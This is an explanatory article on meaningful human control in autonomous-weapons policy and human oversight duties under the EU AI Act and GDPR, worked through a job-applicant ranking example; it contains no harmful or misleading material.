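# Meaningful human control and human oversight in NATO policy and the EU AI Act

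## Human control and human oversight: origins and basic terms

Meaningful human control and human oversight both refer to the broad demand that people stay in charge when a machine takes part in a decision that can seriously harm someone. "Meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. "Human oversight" is the term used in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. NATO and several defence ministries use their own wording. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) found no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control and no place for it in existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

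Suppose a program analyses video from a drone, marks a truck as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike, which an officer must approve. She can click "approve" after four seconds, or she can study the footage and ask what else uses that road before deciding. If she approves, the log will show a human approval either way. For her approval to be more than a formality, she needs time, information about the truck, some idea of how often the program mistakes ordinary trucks for launchers, and a realistic power to say no. A clerk in a benefits office who must sign off on a computer's fraud warning is in much the same position, though the stakes and the law differ.

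### The loop, and control exercised beforehand

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's place in relation to a control loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used this idea to sort robotic weapons into three categories. With a person in the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a person out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires with no human input. The officer with the truck is in the loop because nothing happens until she acts.

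An operator's place in the loop does not show how much control she has. In a follow-up briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because supervision can be so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop. It also compared its terms with those in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without human supervision, so two governments that argue about "autonomous weapons" may mean different machines.

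People cannot always watch a system in real time. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, gives several reasons. An enemy may cut the communications link, or an incoming missile may leave too little time to react. There may also be more machines than people to watch them, or more information than a person can process. In these cases people have to rely on prior control, which means deciding in advance where the system may operate, for how long and against which targets, and setting the conditions under which it must abort.

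Ship defences against missiles combine prior and real-time control. The crew sets the rules of engagement, switches the system on and can switch it off, but nobody presses a button for each incoming missile. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with such defences. When members of parliament questioned the British government about them in June 2013, a minister replied that a person always sets the parameters of any automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

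Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports names for these arrangements proposed by the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini. In "boxed autonomy" people confine the system to an operational box beforehand. In "supervised autonomy" they monitor it at all times and step in when needed, and in "denied autonomy" a person controls every critical event. Boxed autonomy depends on how well people can forecast what will enter the box. A commander can be fairly sure of this for the next hour in an empty stretch of sea, but not in a town. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, accordingly includes time and geography in a proposed test of meaningful human control, along with a third factor, discernment.

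Scholars disagree about whether prior control can ever be enough. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide close to the moment of each attack. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's existing targeting procedures keep enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself, because they will send the weapon only where it can behave as they intend.

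### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 that criticised an ambiguity in British policy. In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor had assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always remain under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let such a drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

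Article 36 objected that the minister's promise excluded very little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if setting parameters is enough, every weapon is under human control. Article 36 therefore added the adjective "meaningful". In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

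The 2013 paper listed what control over an attack requires, at a minimum:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why anyone suggested this object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

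All of this applied to "individual attacks". One attack might include several target objects, but Article 36 held that human control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon went on to make a series of attacks that each needed fresh consideration.

The list rested on an argument about law. A commander must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula fixes where "excessive" begins. The ministry treated this as a hard software problem. Article 36 rejected that view because it held that the law gets its force from people who could break the rules but choose to follow them. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that only the results of an attack matter, and much of the later disagreement is about it.

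The phrase moved quickly into diplomacy. In November 2013, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records, 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Meaningful human control became a major theme of that meeting. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase, leaving it unclear whether it referred to whole weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. In 2019 the states endorsed a principle that humans must retain responsibility, but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, their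 consensus goes no further.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote their primer between the UN meetings of 2014 and 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They feared that "meaningful human control" would become a platitude if it was not defined. To show what the phrase excludes, they took up the example of a man in a room who must press a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. The man fires the weapon, but nobody would call his control meaningful.

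Horowitz and Scharre were equally wary of setting the standard for human control too high. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target since at least the catapult, and that a stone cannot be recalled once thrown. Almost no weapon in history has met the committee's standard, so it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

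They drew three components of their own from how soldiers use weapons now. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, engineers design and test the weapon, and instructors train its operators, so that control is effective. Missile defences on ships pass this test. It is less clear whether they pass Article 36's test, because nobody takes a positive step for each missile. The answer depends on whether switching the system on counts as starting one long attack.

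The primer also distinguished two schools of thought. One sees meaningful human control as a design principle that helps armies obey existing law. The other sees it as an additional rule, so a weapon could satisfy every existing law of war and still be illegal because it lacked such control. Supporters of the additional rule worry most about an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from early in the Iraq War, in 2003, when the American Patriot air defence system wrongly fired on two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots.

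### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers then tried to supply the missing theory. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the decision process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help a stranger, but his phobia stops him. A brainwashed man acts on reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the decision process of the people who build and use it, and derives two necessary conditions for control over it.

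Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons in a situation and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that tracks would register children at the target if they were there and would not report any if they were not. Its behaviour would also change if different facts changed what its users had reason to do. A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail but turned out to be reacting to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

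Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they decided to drink. Similarly, a commander or designer can be responsible for a weapon's behaviour even if they were far away when it fired.

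A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. An air-defence gun, for example, might behave as its users have reason to want: it fires at rockets, spares airliners, and would adjust if the air traffic changed. Its programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, because they were poorly trained, overestimate what the gun can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, because no individual both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. The gap can exist even if nobody meant any harm and the gun never missed. Adding an officer to approve each shot would not help if the officer had the same poor training.

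They accept that, under their theory, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon serves her reasons and she can answer for its use. Control in their sense therefore does not guarantee lawful use. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track. Until someone settles that, engineers have no definite standard to test against.

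### Human oversight in civilian law

"Human oversight" has a separate history that hardly involves weapons and comes partly from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, in application since 2018, gives people a right against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such decisions as an exception, the person can often demand human intervention. The word "solely" raises the officer's problem again, because it is unclear whether a decision is still solely automated if a clerk signs whatever the computer proposes. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

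The other origin is AI ethics. In 2019 an expert group wrote the European Commission's non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" as one of seven requirements. They allow for human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approaches, as well as "human-in-command", where people keep the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system. By then, civilian policy had adopted the military vocabulary of loops but not the word "meaningful".

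The AI Act of 2024 made oversight a legal duty. In the Act, oversight means that people monitor a system in use and can disregard or correct its output or stop the system. Article 14 requires this of high-risk AI systems, those in listed areas or product groups that must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The duty begins with the provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market. As in product safety law, the provider must build the system so that someone can supervise it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has duties of its own. The campaign group Article 36 had started instead with the person who must answer for a death.

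The two vocabularies have since begun to mix. Veluwenkamp (2022) observes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that many people outside the weapons debate now also use the term "meaningful human control".

### Control in name only

Weapons law and civilian law are both open to the failure known in the UN talks as nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish describe it as an illusion of control, in which a person is present, largely to satisfy a policy, but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome. Examples are the officer who has four seconds and no other source of information, and the man with the light bulb.

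*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for an accident when a largely automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in this case the human operator protects the technology.

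Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system had data on the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the blame fell on them and largely missed the designers of the control room and the managers who had tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks.

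A person with enough time and real authority can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily. For example, an officer might approve a recommended strike even though the footage in front of her shows a farm truck. Automation bias is a flaw in the person's judgement, while nominal control is a flaw in the arrangement, but they reinforce each other. Someone who has just approved two hundred correct recommendations, with a few seconds for each, has little reason to look closely at the next. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that growing dependence on computers can weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs, in which case tracing fails as well.

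Governments and alliances have written the demand for control into very different kinds of text.

| Text | Who issued it | Does it bind? | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | European Parliament and Council | Yes, as EU law | "effectively overseen" |
| European Defence Fund Regulation (2021) | European Parliament and Council | Yes, as a condition of funding | "meaningful human control" |
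| Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | NATO allies | No, a political commitment | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Working description of human control | NATO research group HFM-330 | No, research | "informed choices in sufficient time" |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | US Department of Defense | Yes, within the department | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Defence AI policy (2022) | UK Ministry of Defence | No, government policy | "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" |
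| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | States parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons | No | "human responsibility" |

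## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a product requirement for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online AI Act Explorer, reproduces the wording in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had just amended many other parts of the Act but did not change Article 14. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. For civilian systems, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Because Article 14 does not yet apply, any account of what would breach it is an interpretation of the text, unsupported by court decisions.

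### Design, aim and measures

Under paragraph 1, providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The design must include suitable interface tools, such as the screens, alerts and controls a person uses to follow the system and act on it. Even thorough tests before the sale do not satisfy the paragraph if the finished product gives nobody a way to follow and correct it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight, the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This reading fits the word "can" in paragraph 1 but is slightly too simple, because an override is of little use if nobody is looking when the system goes wrong, and paragraph 4 also covers monitoring.

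Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies when the system is used for its intended purpose and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider cannot assume that users will behave ideally. The provider has to account, for example, for busy staff who will predictably stop reading applications and invite whoever is at the top of the list. Oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer therefore has to deal with the risks that those requirements leave, and her job includes more than catching wrong answers, because a system can be accurate by its own measure and still discriminate.

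Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. Providers build some measures into the system before they sell it, "when technically feasible". They identify others for the deployer to carry out, for example a rule that staff must review a sample of rejected applications each week. The feasibility clause applies only to built-in measures, so a provider who cannot build a safeguard in must still find one that the deployer can apply. The option to use "either one or both" types of measure is a bigger weakness, because it could tempt a provider to leave most measures to the instruction manual, which costs the provider almost nothing. Paragraph 1 limits this by requiring the system itself to have the interface tools that oversight needs.

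### A tool that ranks job applicants

Most of the detail is in paragraph 4, which lists five abilities the overseer must have. Suppose a firm receives 400 applications for one bookkeeping job and uses software to rank them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software extracts structured information from each CV, encodes it as a list of numbers, scores how closely those numbers match the ones for the job description, and ranks the candidates. In some newer tools, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does several of these steps at once. A recruiter then receives a shortlist of 20 and decides whom to interview.

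The tool is high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The recruiter's part in the decision does not change this under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning as follows: human involvement cannot change the purpose or the area of a system's intended use. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives almost the same example, in which a manager's sign-off on the final hire does not lower the risk class.

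Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from Article 14 because the provider's own assessment finds that they pose no significant risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the criteria for this exemption ignore automation bias, through which a system meant only to support a human decision may still steer it.

### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Because that qualifier applies to all five, a provider can argue that a modest system needs only modest oversight aids, though the argument is weak for a tool that can end someone's chance of a job.

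The first ability is to understand the system's "relevant" capacities and limitations and to "duly" monitor its operation, so that the overseer can detect and address anomalies. For the ranking tool, this means the provider must document it honestly and give the recruiter some view of its behaviour across many applicants. CVs vary in layout, and Punzi and colleagues note that extracting their contents remains difficult. If the tool loses the work history of everyone who used a two-column layout, the recruiter cannot notice this from a list of 20 names. A provider who knew of the fault and left it out of the instructions, or who offered no way to inspect rejected applications, would breach the clause. The words "relevant" and "duly" leave room to argue about how much the recruiter needs to know and how closely she must be able to monitor the tool.

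Monitoring also needs a standard for what counts as an anomaly. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a provider expects every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the rates are 30% and 40%, and their ratio is 75%, below the provider's threshold. One more woman would have brought the ratio to 100%, so the ratio means little with only twenty applicants. The overseer may still judge the selection fair. She may also judge a selection that meets the threshold unfair, because she has to consider EU non-discrimination law and need not adopt the provider's percentage.

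Second, the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially with systems that supply information or recommendations for a human decision, as the ranking tool does. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision in EU law that names a cognitive bias. Article 14 does not mention any other bias, such as the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a human's.

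Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the clause as requiring only a warning in the manual. They argue that providers must take measures that make over-reliance less likely, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight. They take some possible measures from research on bias in American courts: reminders in the interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that may reveal a pattern. The ranking tool could ask the recruiter to note her own view of a CV before it displays the score. If a warning is enough, a provider breaches the clause only by failing to mention the bias, but on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading a provider that gives a warning could still breach it through the design of the tool. An example would be a provider that puts the warning on page 40 of the manual and shows "best match" in green beside a button marked "reject the rest".

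Both awareness of automation bias and the bias itself would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely shows bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the staff were told and the time stamps on their decisions. If the time stamps showed that a recruiter had decided 400 files in ten minutes, or one and a half seconds each, an expert would need little other evidence of bias. Because a breach can bring a substantial fine, a cautious provider also has a reason to design the tool so that overseers reject too many of its outputs. This would harm the deployer and any applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly.

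The third ability is to interpret the system's output correctly. If a matching score of 0.83 is a similarity score, it measures only how closely the CV resembles the job description. An overseer could mistake it for an 83% chance that the candidate will do the job well. A provider that supplied a score without explaining what it measures would breach the clause. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's compliance and development staff to turn seven articles of the Act and one annex into 488 questions for providers. One of these is which interpretability tools the overseer gets. Such a tool might list the features that most affected a score, or give a counterfactual, such as the score the same candidate would have had without a two-year career break.

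The phrase "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" softens the requirement. Few may be available if the ranking tool runs on another company's closed language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's maker has to give the firm building on it only high-level documentation, while the fuller technical file goes to the authorities alone. The firm is still responsible for compliance. It can test the model from outside, for instance by deleting an item from a CV to see whether the score changes, and it can negotiate for more information in its contract. A provider that chose an opaque model could use the wording to argue that no tools were available, but its case would be weak.

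Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter should be able to set the ranking aside for an unusual vacancy, move candidate 212 onto the shortlist and undo a rejection. Reversal is the hardest of these to provide, because if the tool emails 380 rejections as soon as it finishes ranking, some of those people will have accepted other jobs before she finds the mistake. A provider who offered no way to hold the emails back would have trouble showing compliance. However, no product feature can make her willing to override the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its principles of real oversight that overriding must not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure them by throughput, and that depends on the deployer.

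The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For machinery, the safe state might be a motionless robot arm. For the ranking tool, it could mean that applications stay in the queue, no emails go out and staff can carry on by hand. A button that closed the recruiter's window while the software went on rejecting people in the background would breach the clause, and one that wiped the queue probably would too. The words "or a similar procedure" mean that the provider does not have to fit a literal button, but the system must still halt in a safe state.

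Paragraph 4 is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the paragraph presupposes a framework of control that is difficult to establish for agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a partial answer, arguing that people can set limits beforehand, inspect what the agent did and revise the limits in a way that is compatible with Article 14. This approach is similar to boxed autonomy in weapons, but for civilian use. The provider would still have to supply a way to stop an agent that misbehaves within its limits.

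### Enabled to oversee

Paragraph 4 requires only that the people overseeing a system be "enabled" to do so, so a recruiter could have excellent tools and still approve every shortlist unread. Article 26 covers deployers' choice of competent people with enough authority. The Act's article on AI literacy does not ensure that those people use their tools either. Since July 2026 it has required providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under wording added by the European Parliament and Council, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

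Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider is responsible for whether overseers are actually aware of their bias, because the requirement of effective oversight is meaningless unless somebody assesses whether the measures work. They are right about testing, since a provider that never tried its warnings on real recruiters has little basis for claiming that the warnings enable anything. But "effectively" in paragraph 1 qualifies what people *can* do. The text therefore supports a case against a provider whose design fails with ordinary, attentive users much more strongly than a case based on one recruiter who ignored a good design.

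### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such people must each confirm the match before staff can turn him away because of it.

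This wording is firmer than paragraph 4's because the measures must "ensure" the double check, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is missing. How much protection the rule adds depends on how "separately" is interpreted. If each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. Two colleagues who look at the same confidence score and talk to each other will do worse, because whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the second. Article 14 leaves open whether the second checker may see the first one's answer.

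The double check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This wide exception lets a member state remove the requirement in fields where mistakes can do the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right against solely automated decisions. This right applies to fully automated recruitment, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). If software alone had rejected candidate 212, she could invoke Article 22, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the tool and gives her no right of her own.

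The hard cases concern the word "solely". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as covering cases where the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a firm can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still take an automated decision under Article 22. The ranking tool could be such a case if it gave the recruiter all five abilities and the recruiter invited the top 20 every time.

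Article 22 of the GDPR may change under amendments proposed by the Commission. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that they would weaken the article, because a firm could use the design of its own service to justify automation. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not yet adopted its own, The Paypers reported in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

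### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two articles by what happens if the person does nothing. The person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them. It is corrective if the process reaches a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux propose that "in the loop" should mean constitutive involvement and "on the loop" corrective involvement. Involvement is constitutive when a computer acts only after a human approves, and corrective when the computer gives the human a short time to veto before it acts, although the two screens might look almost alike.

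Corrective involvement can happen at different times. A synchronous overseer watches live and can stop an output before it takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs daily or weekly and can only improve later decisions. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaved. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, where nobody could intervene in time but someone can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

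They also distinguish a person's causal role from her thinking. In a complementary arrangement, she could have reached the same judgement without the system, but in a hybrid one she could not, because she sees the case partly through the system's representations. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that she sees risk in its terms, even when she overrules it. A recruiter who has read a thousand of the tool's rankings may likewise have absorbed its criteria for a good candidate, which would make her a poorer check on it.

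On Baum and Laux's account, Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, depends on whether there was a gate, meaning a person who had to approve the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a working switch, meaning someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so. They conclude that a well-made switch may protect people better than the gate Article 22 appears to require, because a gatekeeper can approve everything without looking.

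The ranking tool example gives this claim some support. The recruiter has to approve each interview, so she reviews the 20 people on the shortlist. The other 380 are rejected by default, and nothing in her job brings them to her attention. Suppose there were also an auditor who did not approve interviews, but compared selection rates across vacancies, sampled rejected applications and could suspend the tool. He would be far more likely than the recruiter to discover that the tool was misreading two-column CVs.

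But the claim compares a diligent watcher with a careless approver. If both neglect their work or are away, the invitations stop for lack of approval and somebody will soon complain, while the tool carries on without the watcher. If both are diligent, the approver can stop a bad decision before it harms anyone, whereas a weekly review comes too late for an applicant whom the tool rejected on Monday. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. A person who only watches must stay alert with less practice and less to do, so moving from approving to watching can make good oversight harder. Their argument is also conceptual, and they don't measure how watchers perform against approvers. Because they define an overseer as someone prepared and able to intervene, part of the watcher's advantage is true by definition.

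Article 14 fits Baum and Laux's account imperfectly. The double check in paragraph 5, the article's only rule for a specific type of system, is a gate in their sense because no one may act on a match until two people confirm it. The clause on automation bias also covers people who use a system's recommendations to make decisions, many of whom are gatekeepers. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms, and they accept that one person can hold both roles, though this creates conflicts of interest and increases the risk of automation bias. Where the only plausible overseer is already the gatekeeper, they suggest adding an independent, higher-level reviewer who looks at patterns. For the bookkeeping job, that means keeping both the recruiter, who can stop a bad invitation, and the auditor, who can find out what happened to the other 380.

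## Who must carry out oversight under the AI Act, by when and to what standard

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the firm with 400 applications for its bookkeeping job, to carry out that oversight. The deployers' duty does not yet apply, and for recruitment tools it starts on 2 December 2027. Until then, no authority can fine the firm under Article 26 for leaving its tool unsupervised.

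### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the consolidated text reproduced online in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. For the firm, competence would mean the recruiter knows what bookkeepers do and what a matching score measures. Authority would mean she can put candidate 212 on the shortlist without asking the manager who bought the software. Support presumably includes enough time, but Article 26 sets no minimum for time or training, and the firm may organise its staff as it likes.

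Article 26 requires the firm to use and monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the firm suspects that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must stop using the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. For example, if the recruiter discovers that the tool misreads two-column CVs, and that layout is common among applicants from one country, the fault may amount to discrimination. The firm must act even without proof, because "reason to consider" that there is a risk is enough. In this respect Article 26 is stricter than Article 14, which requires only that somebody be able to stop the system.

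Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A firm that keeps them for only six months could delete the evidence before a rejected applicant finds a lawyer. The firm must tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its own staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

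Some deployers have different duties. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect must generally ask a court or similar authority for permission within 48 hours. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a match. This partly makes up for the exception that can free them from Article 14's two-person check.

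Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe, among other things, how they will carry out human oversight, and notify the authority of the results. A benefits office using fraud-detection software would have to do this, but an ordinary private firm using AI to hire a bookkeeper would not.

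### What the provider has to supply

The deployer depends on three provider duties, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Article 9 requires the provider, throughout the system's life, to identify known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, including those that help the deployer monitor it. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

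These duties support each other when they are carried out well. The provider identifies two-column CVs as a problem in its risk assessment, the log records each CV that the tool failed to read properly, and the provider instructs the recruiter to open those files herself. If the provider misses the problem, the recruiter probably will too. Because Article 26 ties monitoring to the instructions, a provider who writes instructions with little detail also limits what the deployer must monitor.

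Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. A firm that turned a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool would take on the design duties in Article 14. The chatbot's original provider would have to share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough to specify this.

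### Dates and fines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities were late.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
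| AI in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for existing systems is generous. If the provider of the ranking tool lawfully sells a single copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Firms that use those copies are also exempt from Article 26. Providers update software often, so the reach of the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

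The Commission may also limit the oversight requirement for products covered by Annex I where other EU product law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Breaches of most duties on high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The higher figure is the ceiling for large companies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to smaller companies, which since July 2026 have included "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. National authorities usually enforce the rules, but the Commission's AI Office does so in most cases where one corporate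 group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human fallback behind an AI system is real. A buyer could, for example, require the provider to pay a fixed sum if nobody catches a serious error. Member states must also adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, which will make it easier for injured people to obtain evidence and prove that a product was defective. That may help a patient harmed by an insulin pump, but product liability does not cover the loss of a job interview.

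### Adding a person to avoid the high-risk rules

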